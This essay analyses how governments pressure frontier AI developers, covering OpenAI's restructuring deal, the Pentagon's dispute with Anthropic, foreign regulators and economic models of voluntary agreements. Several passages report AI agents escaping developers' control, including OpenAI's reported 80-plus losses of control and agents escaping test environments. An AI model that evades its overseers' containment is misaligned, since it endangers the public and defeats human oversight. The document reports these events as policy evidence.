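OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most fields, benefits all of humanity. By late 2024 it wanted a more conventional corporate structure, and its investors had given it reasons to hurry. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* reports that $6.6 billion of investment would become debt unless the company restructured. Half of a later $40 billion investment from the Japanese company SoftBank also depended on the change.

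Two state attorneys general could have obstructed OpenAI's recapitalization. Kathy Jennings of Delaware legally represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Rob Bonta of California supervises charitable assets in his state. Charity law gave neither of them authority over AI models themselves, but a long court fight over the nonprofit's assets could have driven away OpenAI's investors.

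Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After talks with both attorneys general, the company announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. That September, after reports linking chatbot conversations to suicides, Jennings and Bonta urged OpenAI's board to "amplify safety". According to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*, they also noted in their letter that the restructuring was subject to review. This put pressure on the board without an explicit threat.

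Bonta and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding on 27 October 2025, and Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware statement contain these main conditions:

- On safety and security, directors of the new for-profit company may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
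- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can observe the for-profit board's meetings but cannot be a member of that board.
- Within a year, at least one more director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- The nonprofit must give Bonta 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change of mission or a move of either headquarters out of California.
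- The company must publish a report on its mission at least annually, and its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

A San Francisco court hears any disputes, and neither side can end the memorandum alone. But the memorandum sets no fines and doesn't specifically require OpenAI to report a dangerous test result or a security incident. The attorneys general had used their powers over charities as leverage, and most of what they obtained concerns who makes decisions.

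The agreements secured a large change from OpenAI's first plan but only a modest one from the arrangements already in place. Kolter told the Associated Press that they largely confirmed his committee's existing role, as Fortune (2025) reported, and the memorandum itself traces the committee's powers to a board decision of September 2024. However, OpenAI must now warn Bonta before materially altering those powers. Critics still thought the deal was "full of holes", according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

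The record since then is mixed. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested two model delays and met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring. He did not give enough detail to show whether the 2025 agreements made any difference. The campaign also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had dedicated staff to oversee the company. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 groups asked Bonta to revisit the deal, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

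The Hugging Face attack was a more serious test. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". Outsiders do not know whether anyone told the safety committee. The attack took place about two weeks later.

On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit, appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board and announced that he would strengthen the committee's work. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that his appointment met the condition for a second separate director, about six weeks before the deadline, but points out that the other nine directors sit on both boards. It also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. The Conversation found that the word "safely" had been dropped from a mission statement in a tax filing covering 2024. But the memorandum protects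 the wording in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so the filing alone does not prove a breach.

California Attorney General Bonta began a formal investigation in September 2026 and then subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into its security incidents (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Bonta sued the company on 16 November.

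The suit makes two claims, one under California's law against unfair business practices and one for public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Neither is a claim for breach of the memorandum. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the allegations.

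The state is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. If a court counted each loss as one violation, 80 of them would cost each defendant $200,000, though a court might count differently. The lawsuit's other effects would probably matter more than the penalties. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor whom Myrow interviewed, thinks a judge could order better monitoring and that the exchange of evidence could produce a fuller account of what happened.

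The attorneys general had the most leverage before they approved OpenAI's restructuring. They gave up most of it at once when they approved the deal, even though OpenAI's obligations run for years. They could have kept more by approving the deal in stages, for example by requiring proof that the safety committee had its own staff before OpenAI could sell shares to the public.

### The Pentagon's attempt to loosen Anthropic's restrictions

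Governments can also use leverage to weaken a developer's safeguards. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later negotiations, the company sought assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

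Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept the Pentagon's terms. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would restrict military use of its products. He also threatened to compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The threats were hard to reconcile, because compelling cooperation implied that the military needed Claude, the same model the designation would treat as too risky to use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused, and the Pentagon went ahead with the designation. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

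This was an ultimatum in George's sense, and it did not change Anthropic's position. The contract was small compared with the company's annualised revenue, then about $14 billion. Giving way would also have damaged Anthropic's credibility with staff and customers who valued its restrictions.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a company that criticised them.

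On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorised. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that openly enforcing restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers.

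The rulings can coexist because they concern different laws. The appeals court's decision lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but does not ban it across the government. The court delayed the effect of its ruling, and in late September Anthropic was considering a further appeal. If the majority's reasoning stands, a later administration might use it for the opposite purpose, to exclude a developer whose agents repeatedly escape its control.

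### What Italy, Indonesia, Malaysia and China have done

Italy has no developer comparable to OpenAI, but its data protection authority, the Garante, got results within a month. At the end of March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, citing a data leak, no clear legal basis for training on personal data, and no age checks. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

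In April the Garante published conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had until 30 April to explain its use of data and give people ways to object, until 31 May to submit a plan for age verification, and until 30 September to put it into effect. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI met the first set of demands. The Garante made access depend on steps it could check. Other European regulators had started asking similar questions, so OpenAI had to consider more than the Italian market.

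This advantage ended in February 2024, when Ireland's regulator took the lead on new cases under EU rules because OpenAI had established its European base there. The Garante could still penalise earlier conduct, and in December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI appealed the fine.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, on successive days in January 2026, after users made sexualised images of real people without their consent. Malaysia's regulator had already sent notices to xAI and to X, the social network through which many people use Grok, but thought the companies' answers relied too heavily on users reporting abuse. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X described new safeguards. Indonesian officials warned that they could block Grok again.

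The two bans probably contributed to the changes, but Britain and California's Department of Justice had also opened investigations. A small state's threat is more effective when larger markets object to the same thing at the same time. A block is also easier to defend when the harm is visible and the remedy is simple. The harm was visible in Grok's images, but Indonesia and Malaysia could not have used those images to check how safely xAI was training its next model.

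Chinese regulators often begin by summoning a company for talks, a practice called *yuetan*. Officials describe the problem, ask for an explanation and set out what they expect. The Cybersecurity Law authorizes them to do this over security risks. In April 2021 regulators summoned 34 internet companies, gave them a month to correct their practices and had them publish pledges to comply. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoors.

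A summons is quick and gives a company a chance to comply before officials impose a penalty. It works because the same authorities can fine a company or remove its apps, and because Chinese firms have little chance of stopping them in court. The public may learn that a meeting took place but not what the company agreed to, so outsiders have difficulty checking these commitments.

### The legal limit on informal pressure in the United States

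American officials have less freedom to hint at punishment when they make a request. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that sent distributors notices listing books it found unsuitable for young people. The commission could not prosecute anyone, but its notices mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions, and police officers visited distributors afterwards. The Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though distributors were formally free to ignore the notices.

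The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had told insurers she would be less interested in pursuing their violations if they stopped doing business with the NRA. All nine justices agreed that, if true, this would violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not coerce private companies to punish or suppress speech. To tell the two apart, courts consider the official's tone, whether the official has power over the company and mentioned consequences, and whether the company felt threatened.

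The legality of a demand on an AI developer depends largely on its content. An official who asks a developer to secure its test environments is mainly concerned with the company's conduct rather than its speech. An official who threatens an unrelated contract because a company criticised the government is close to doing what Lin found unlawful. Demands about what a chatbot may say are harder to classify, because American courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a model's output.

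The protection is weaker in practice than these rulings suggest. In 2025 a lower court found Vullo immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. Many companies would also rather give in quietly than sue a regulator they have to deal with for years. An official who wants an agreement to survive a legal challenge should put the demand in writing, connect it to a power the agency has, and give a lawful reason for any consequence.

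### What developers can use against a government

Developers have money to spend on politics. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic has given $20 million to an opposing group. Companies also change what they lobby for as their circumstances change. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI transparency, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

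Critics say OpenAI had earlier used the courts to pressure supporters of SB 53. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, received a subpoena demanding his communications about the law. He called it intimidation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that the company wanted evidence for its dispute with Musk and had not opposed the law. Whatever the motive, a small organisation has to spend money and time answering such a demand, and governments often depend on these groups for technical advice and political support.

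Relocation is another source of leverage. Asianet Newsable, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Altman assured Bonta shortly before the 2025 agreement that OpenAI would stay and expand in California. The state has a lot to lose. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) puts AI-related venture capital in California in 2026 at $366 billion, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and reports that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

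California sued OpenAI anyway, and a company's threat to leave the state has limits. A company can move its headquarters more easily than its researchers, and it would still have to obey California law when dealing with customers there. The threat is more credible for projects that have not started, such as a data centre that several states want.

Governments also depend on the models they are trying to constrain. When Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, he gave the Pentagon and some others six months, a sign that it was hard to replace. An agency can reduce this dependence by keeping contracts with several developers, although that helps less if they all refuse the same term. Government testers also rely on developers' cooperation. A developer that resents a new demand could give the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart less access to unreleased models, leaving officials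 less informed just as they were considering stronger measures.

Developers can also appeal to officials' fear of losing the lead to China. The argument has some force, because an American rule does not bind a Chinese developer and a long delay could matter in a close race. But it is much stronger against a six-month halt in training than against a duty to report incidents within 72 hours. Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the rivalry. Nvidia has argued that restricting chip sales to China helps its Chinese competitors, while Anthropic has called for stricter controls to preserve the American lead. When a company cites competition with China, an official can ask how many days the proposed rule would delay its next release and what evidence supports the estimate.

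## Estimating what a threat is worth

A threat works on a developer only if the company expects officials to carry it out and would lose something important if they did. Anthropic had good reason to believe the Pentagon's threat, but it had more to lose by giving in. Since the 1990s, economists have studied similar choices by polluters that sign voluntary agreements to avoid a law. Officials can use these models to estimate roughly how much a company will concede under a threat.

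### What a company will accept

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, model a regulator and a polluter who negotiate over how much pollution to cut. If they fail to agree, the legislature may pass a law. In the simplest form of the model, the company accepts an agreement if:

cost of the agreement ≤ probability of a law × cost of that law

Suppose a law would cost a developer $400 million a year. (The figures here and in the variations below are invented.) If the company thinks the law has a 30% chance of passing, its expected cost is $120 million a year, and the company will accept an agreement that costs up to that amount. If it thinks the chance is only 10%, the most it will accept falls to $40 million. A law twice as expensive but half as likely to pass would leave that limit unchanged.

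The same money may buy more safety under an agreement than under a law. SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of teaching notes on Charles Kolstad's economics textbook, explains that a company usually cuts pollution more cheaply when it can choose the method. If that freedom let a developer carry out each safety measure for three-quarters of what it would cost under a law, $120 million would pay for 40 per cent of the law's measures instead of 30 per cent.

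*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) found that a regulator and a single company can always reach an agreement that both prefer to waiting for the legislature. But when a law is less likely, the threat is weaker and the company usually agrees to do less.

A threat's value depends on how likely the company thinks it is to be carried out. Officials can approximate that probability by multiplying the chances of each step. Suppose a bill has a 0.8 chance of passing the House, then 0.6 in the Senate, 0.5 of getting the president's signature or surviving his veto, and 0.8 of withstanding a court challenge. Its overall chance is about 0.19. The company's lobbyists will probably recognize how quickly the odds shrink, even if supporters overlook it because each step seems achievable.

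An agreement is also worth less to a company if the law might pass anyway. If signing only lowers the chance of a law from 0.3 to 0.2, the company saves an expected 0.1 × $400 million, or $40 million a year, and won't accept an agreement that costs more than that. *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements*, a comparison of four countries, argues that regulators' ability to make credible commitments largely explains how each country uses such agreements. The Netherlands had over 100 of them, while the United States had difficulty implementing any. A US developer today has good reason to doubt that an agreement will protect it, because a deal with the White House doesn't stop Congress from legislating or California from suing.

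Officials can also run the calculation backwards. If a developer accepts terms costing $60 million a year to avoid a law that would cost it $400 million a year, it apparently believes that signing lowers the chance of that law by at least 15 percentage points. But this inference fails if the company wanted good publicity, would have taken the same measures anyway, or doesn't intend to keep its promise.

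### Delay and lobbying

A threat loses value when the penalty is years away. Suppose the developer plans five years ahead and the law would take effect at the start of the third year. The developer would pay $400 million a year in only three of the five years. At a probability of 0.3, its expected cost is $360 million, so it would have reason to accept an agreement costing up to $72 million a year for five years. The delay alone lowers that ceiling from $120 million a year to $72 million, before accounting for interest.

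Delay also affects whether the company keeps its word. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, assumes that no court will enforce the agreement, so the regulator can punish a breach only by asking the legislature for a law. Because passing a law takes time, a company gains by signing almost any terms, even ones it plans to break. An official should therefore be suspicious of a promise that would cost the company far more than the threat behind it is worth.

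A developer can also lobby instead of agreeing. If spending $20 million a year on lobbying would cut the cost of the law from $400 million to $250 million, and the law had a 30% chance of passing, refusing an agreement would have an expected cost of 20 + 0.3 × 250, or $95 million. The most the developer would accept in costs from an agreement would then fall from $120 million to $95 million. Lobbying can also change the chance that the law passes. Glachant (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, treats that chance as the result of a contest between polluters and environmental groups. The rival political groups that AI developers fund are in a similar contest.

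An agreement can still be a good choice for the government when lobbying is effective, because lobbying can weaken the law even more than it weakens the agreement. In Glachant's 2004 model, the legislature always passes a law, but a polluter can offer campaign contributions in exchange for a weaker limit. If the key legislator gives public welfare a weight of 0.25 and contributions a weight of 0.75, the law requires only 25 per cent of the ideal reduction in pollution under Glachant's cost function. The polluter spends three times as much on contributions as on the reduction itself. To avoid both expenses, it would accept an agreement requiring up to 50 per cent of the ideal reduction.

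That result assumes the company complies. If nobody can enforce the agreement, the outcome depends on how much the company cares about future costs. A company that values a dollar of cost in the next period at 64 cents today will keep a promise of up to 40 per cent of the ideal reduction, which is still better than the law. One that values it at 16 cents will keep a promise of only 20 per cent, which is worse than the law. Glachant (2007), in *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, concludes that unenforceable agreements can be better than legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither the company nor the regulator heavily discounts the future. Lobbying may well be that effective in frontier AI, but a company that fears losing its lead within months probably does discount the future heavily.

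### When rivals let others pay

If a threat covers a whole industry, every company gains when the industry avoids a law, including companies that did nothing to prevent it. This is the free-rider problem. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003; final version published 2008) illustrates it with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 units to 16 and threatens a tax of $4 a unit if the firms don't do so voluntarily. The table shows each firm's profit, with Firm 1's first.

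| | Firm 2 takes part | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 takes part | $96, $96 | $84, $100 |
| Firm 1 stays out | $100, $84 | $64, $64 |

If both take part, either can gain $4 by leaving the other to do all the work. If neither does, both pay the tax and earn $64. So there are two stable outcomes, and in each, one firm makes the whole cut while the other makes none. The firm doing the work earns less than it would if they shared it, but it would lose another $20 by quitting. The industry still meets its target, but at a higher total cost than if the firms had shared the work.

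Dawson and Segerson extend this to any number of identical firms and show that the stable group is the smallest one whose members still gain by taking part. Suppose five AI developers each expect a law to cost them $120 million a year, and that a joint safety programme costing $300 million would persuade Congress not to pass it. Three developers could fund the programme for $100 million each. If one left, the other two would give up, because $150 million each is more than the law would cost them, so all three have a reason to stay. A fourth developer has no reason to join, because the programme survives without it.

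Developers may also all fail to act. No single developer would pay $300 million to avoid an expected cost of $120 million, so if each expects the others to refuse, all of them will. In *Voluntary Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control*, Segerson and Wu (2003) studied farmers facing a tax based on the total pollution in their area. They found that a well-designed threat can remove the incentive to free-ride, but that it can still be stable for everyone to do nothing. Officials can reduce that risk by getting a few large companies to make commitments that take effect only when enough others have signed.

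Requiring every company to sign can weaken an agreement's terms. In *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Manzini (2000) finds that the "toughest firm" essentially determines what a regulator can negotiate with several companies. If a government insists on one agreement that every frontier developer will sign, it should expect terms close to what the most resistant developer will accept. It could instead negotiate stricter terms with the willing companies and threaten the others with legislation.

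### What the government should accept

The government has to make a similar comparison. A certain but weaker agreement is worth accepting if it does more good than the stronger law multiplied by its chance of passing. To continue the example:

| Option | Cost to the developer | Benefit to the public | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light agreement | $40 million | $220 million | $180 million |
| Heavier agreement | $120 million | $480 million | $360 million |
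| Law | $400 million | $1,000 million | $600 million |

At a probability of 0.3, the law has an expected net benefit of $180 million. The government should therefore refuse anything weaker than the light agreement, while the company will refuse anything more expensive than the heavier one. Both sides gain from any deal in between. If officials can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, they should get terms that cost the company close to $120 million. If the company can make that offer, the cost will be close to $40 million. Segerson and Miceli find that when a law is likely enough, an agreement can reach the ideal level of protection, but it may fall short if the company has enough bargaining power to keep the terms weaker.

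Bargaining power depends partly on which side can more easily wait. The two attorneys general had a strong position because OpenAI needed to finish its restructuring quickly. An administration that has already announced a signing ceremony has a weak position, because its officials will be embarrassed if the company walks away.

*Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) gives two reasons why a moderate agreement can be better than gambling on a stricter law. Officials avoid the work of getting a bill through the legislature, and the first protective measures usually do more good per dollar than later ones. In the example, the heavier agreement costs 30 per cent as much as the law but provides 48 per cent of its benefit.

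Safety measures don't always work that way. A developer that secures four of the five routes into its network may be almost as easy to rob as before. If the heavier agreement produced a benefit of only $150 million, its net benefit would be $30 million, and officials would do better to hold out for a 0.3 chance of the law. Before officials accept a partial measure, they need to know whether it does any good without the parts the company refused.

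Fleckinger and Glachant also warn that a company can negotiate easier terms by making modest improvements before talks start. In their model, officials can make a law more likely by working harder for it, but they work less hard if the company has already improved, which weakens the threat. They find that these early steps reduce overall welfare if the regulator then seeks an agreement, but increase it if the regulator can only legislate. A new safety policy that a developer publishes just before talks may be useful, but officials shouldn't reduce their demands by more than the policy is worth.

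### The price of leaving the decision open

Staying uncommitted lets a government learn more and hold a coalition together, but companies notice the hesitation. If a committee chair's promise to "keep all options open" leads the developer to lower its estimated probability of a law from 0.3 to 0.15, the most it will spend on safety measures falls from $120 million to $60 million a year. By staying flexible, the government loses $60 million a year of safety measures it could otherwise have obtained.

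The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that threats are hard to believe because the person making one would often rather not carry it out. Developers know, for example, that many legislators would prefer not to pass a divisive AI law in an election year. Schelling's solution was for the person making the threat to give up some of their freedom to back down. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he added that a demand for action needs a deadline, because otherwise the other side can keep putting off compliance. He also pointed out that a threat only works alongside an assurance that compliance will prevent the punishment.

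Schelling described an option for people who can't fully commit to a threat. They can make a "threat that leaves something to chance" by starting a process they don't entirely control. Dean Acheson did much the same in March 1949, when he told the Dutch foreign minister what Congress would do about military aid. An official working on AI policy can credibly say, "If we have no agreement by March, I don't think I can stop this bill," if the bill exists and has enough support.

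Staged commitments also fit Schelling's advice to divide a large threat into a series of smaller ones. Most companies would doubt that a government would ban a model over one late report, but they might well believe that it would impose a small fine. Imposing that fine the first time would give them more reason to take the next threat seriously, whereas ignoring the first missed deadline would lead them to expect the same next time.

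The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways to make a threat convincing in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). Leaders can sink costs by spending money on preparations whether or not they end up acting. Or they can tie their hands, usually by committing publicly, so that they would lose support if they backed down. Both are convincing because a leader who was bluffing would be less willing to do either. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war.

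In AI policy, a government could sink costs by hiring inspectors and drafting detailed rules before a law passes. By that measure, the small budget of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre is a weak signal. A government could tie its hands by announcing the date of a vote, as long as voters care enough to punish a leader who cancels it. Voters are less certain to care that much about AI safety than about a military crisis, so a public promise to regulate may not commit a politician to much.

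Officials lose less leverage from ambiguity if they are vague about what they will do but clear that they will do something. Suppose half of a coalition wants a licensing law that would cost the developer $700 million a year, and the other half wants a reporting law that would cost $100 million a year. If the company sees a 30% chance that one of them will pass and thinks each is equally likely, a risk-neutral company would spend up to $120 million a year on concessions to avoid the threat, the same as if the coalition had agreed on a single law costing $400 million. A cautious company might spend more to avoid the $700 million outcome. The coalition loses leverage only if its disagreement makes the company think that neither law will pass.

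### Evidence from pollution programmes

The 33/50 programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is the most studied American example. In the early 1990s, the agency asked companies to voluntarily cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. According to *Penalties Required*, an article on Earth.org, the programme aimed to cut releases from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995, and it met its goal a year early. About 1,300 companies took part.

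The headline result exaggerates what the programme achieved. The baseline was 1988, so companies' reductions from before the programme also counted towards its target. Two of the 17 chemicals also damage the ozone layer, and companies had to phase them out under separate rules.

Researchers disagree about how much of the remaining decline the programme caused. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon (1999) compared chemical companies that joined the programme with those that didn't, using data from 1991 to 1993 and adjusting for the kinds of company that tend to volunteer. They estimated that the programme cut releases by about 28 per cent. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2006) excluded the two ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted the others by their danger to health, and found that the chemical industry's apparent improvement disappeared. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007) concluded that participants had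 largely continued an existing downward trend. The later studies are more convincing because they address the two most obvious alternative explanations.

The programme is an imperfect test of Segerson and Miceli's model because the EPA did not openly threaten anyone. Innes and Sam (2008) quote its assurance that participation was "enforcement neutral", meaning that it would not treat companies more strictly for staying out or more leniently for joining. Innes and Sam nevertheless found that participants received fewer inspections afterwards, that the prospect of fewer inspections encouraged companies to join, and that participation reduced pollution.

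A study of metal finishing, which includes electroplating, is a more direct test. *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2008) examined a period when the industry had a voluntary scheme, the Strategic Goals Program, and also faced possible new regulation, which made it possible to estimate the effects of the scheme and the threat separately. According to a Boston College summary, *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation*, voluntary commitments had little effect on emissions, while the threat of regulation reduced them significantly. This supports the model's main claim. It also suggests that officials could credit a voluntary scheme with improvements that companies made because they feared a law.

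Companies in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme faced little penalty for breaking their promises. The trade association now called the American Chemistry Council started the US programme after a 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, dates it to 1989 and describes it as a response to negative public opinion. Members had to adopt codes covering matters such as pollution prevention and plant safety, but in its early years the programme didn't require outside auditors to check compliance.

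King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with data on about 3,600 US facilities from 1987 to 1996. They compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members, adjusting for each facility's size and industry. Members tended to pollute more than similar companies when they joined, and they improved more slowly than non-members afterwards. King and Lenox concluded that companies could use membership to protect their reputations without doing what it required, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

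Companies choose whether to join, so simply comparing members with non-members could mislead. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this using data from 1988 to 2001, and estimated that membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Their estimate makes it harder to argue that the programme merely attracted companies with more difficult problems.

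The industry later added independent certification, and King became more hopeful about what self-regulation can achieve. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, he argues that effective programmes discipline members using pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

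The broadest assessment came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. Its 2003 review, *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*, drew on new case studies and judged these programmes' environmental effectiveness "often questionable" and their economic efficiency "generally low". It also argued that many would work better if governments seriously threatened to use other tools when companies missed their targets. Because the review synthesises cases, it doesn't measure how often a credible threat succeeds. But its conclusion fits the studies of metal finishing and Responsible Care, and none of this evidence gives officials much reason to expect large changes from promises alone.

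### Where frontier AI does not fit the model

The free-rider model works for pollution because one company can make up for another. If a factory emits two tons less, its neighbour can emit two tons more without changing the total. AI developers often can't make up for one another. If four companies protect their models carefully and a fifth lets its model escape, the extra work of the four doesn't undo the damage. A stable group of three volunteers might therefore satisfy Congress without removing the danger. The free-rider model is a better fit for shared work, such as funding safety research or building common tests.

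Officials also have no unit for measuring AI safety. US law required factories to report their toxic releases every year, which let researchers check the official account of the 33/50 program. No comparable public record exists for escaped agents or failed safety tests. Without one, a government can't easily tell whether a $120 million agreement produced $480 million of public benefit or almost none. It may gain more at first by demanding information than by imposing a stricter rule it can't evaluate.

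A developer may want some of what a law offers, for example if it overrides state rules or sets requirements that smaller rivals would struggle to meet, though economists generally model the law as a pure cost to the company. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its transparency law. Officials may gain very little by threatening such a company with regulation, and could gain more by offering a law it wants in exchange for stricter terms.

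The cost of a law is also harder to estimate than the cost of a chimney filter. A developer delayed by two months might spend a few million dollars on wages, or it might lose its lead and much of its market value, depending on whether rivals face the same delay. A rule that applies to everyone may therefore be much cheaper for a company than the same promise made alone. The simple formula compares one agreement with one law, so it leaves out what competitors do.

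Most of these models also assume that the regulator wants what is best for society. In the Anthropic case, the Pentagon used its leverage to loosen the company's restrictions. Officials may also care more about an announcement before an election than about whether a developer complies a year later. In such cases, a more credible threat gives officials more power but doesn't necessarily produce a safer agreement.

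The chance that a law will pass can change faster than the parties can negotiate. An accident may make a stalled bill popular within a week, and an election may end its chances as quickly. A developer that signed an agreement when it thought a law had a 30% chance of passing has less reason to comply if the chance falls to 10%. Officials can protect against this by asking for the most expensive steps early, while the threat is strong, or by making the agreement legally enforceable.

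Finally, the models treat a later law as adequate punishment for a broken promise. A regulator can respond to an extra year of pollution by demanding larger cuts afterwards, although some of the harm will be permanent. But if a developer publishes the parameters of a dangerous AI model, people can copy them within hours, and no later law can reliably get them back. When breaking a promise would cause harm that can't be reversed, officials need a way to stop the release before it happens, which a threat to legislate next year doesn't give them.

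## Choosing the first demand and ordering the stages

A developer that would reject a full set of constraints may still accept one small demand. Officials have to choose which demand to make first and how much to add at each stage. In a well-ordered sequence, each stage gives officials information or working arrangements they need for the next.

### From disclosure to limits on release

Disclosure is usually the easiest first demand. It takes some of the developer's staff time and creates a little legal risk, since anyone can later compare its conduct with what it published. Officials learn which dangers the company tests for and which results it considers unacceptable, although the company decides what to include. They also get written definitions they can use in later demands. For example, once a developer has stated what it counts as a serious incident, officials can ask it to report each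 one.

Incident reports are riskier for developers because they can embarrass a company and supply evidence against it. In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, the company's own count of the times it lost control of agents could affect the penalty. A developer may therefore ask for leniency if it reports promptly. The reports show what goes wrong in practice and how quickly the company notices, but a long list of incidents may only mean that the company monitors its models well. The reports also help government testers decide what to examine, so if several agents have escaped from test environments, the testers can start with containment.

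Giving those testers early access lets officials see what a model can do before the public can use it, but it also takes engineers away from other work, exposes trade secrets and may delay a product. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky (2024) warned that a model can appear harmless until someone prompts it differently, trains it further or gives it more tools. Testers who can only type questions into the finished product may miss a great deal. With deeper access, officials can tie later obligations to a test result.

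Outside auditors examine the company as well as its models. The developer pays their fees and gives them access to internal records, where they might find something investors dislike. Auditors check procedures and can establish whether the model that went on sale was the one the government tested. The White House Accord put outside audits early, with a deadline at the end of 2026. Officials need auditors before they can rely on a security standard, because a company's own claim that its network is safe is weak evidence.

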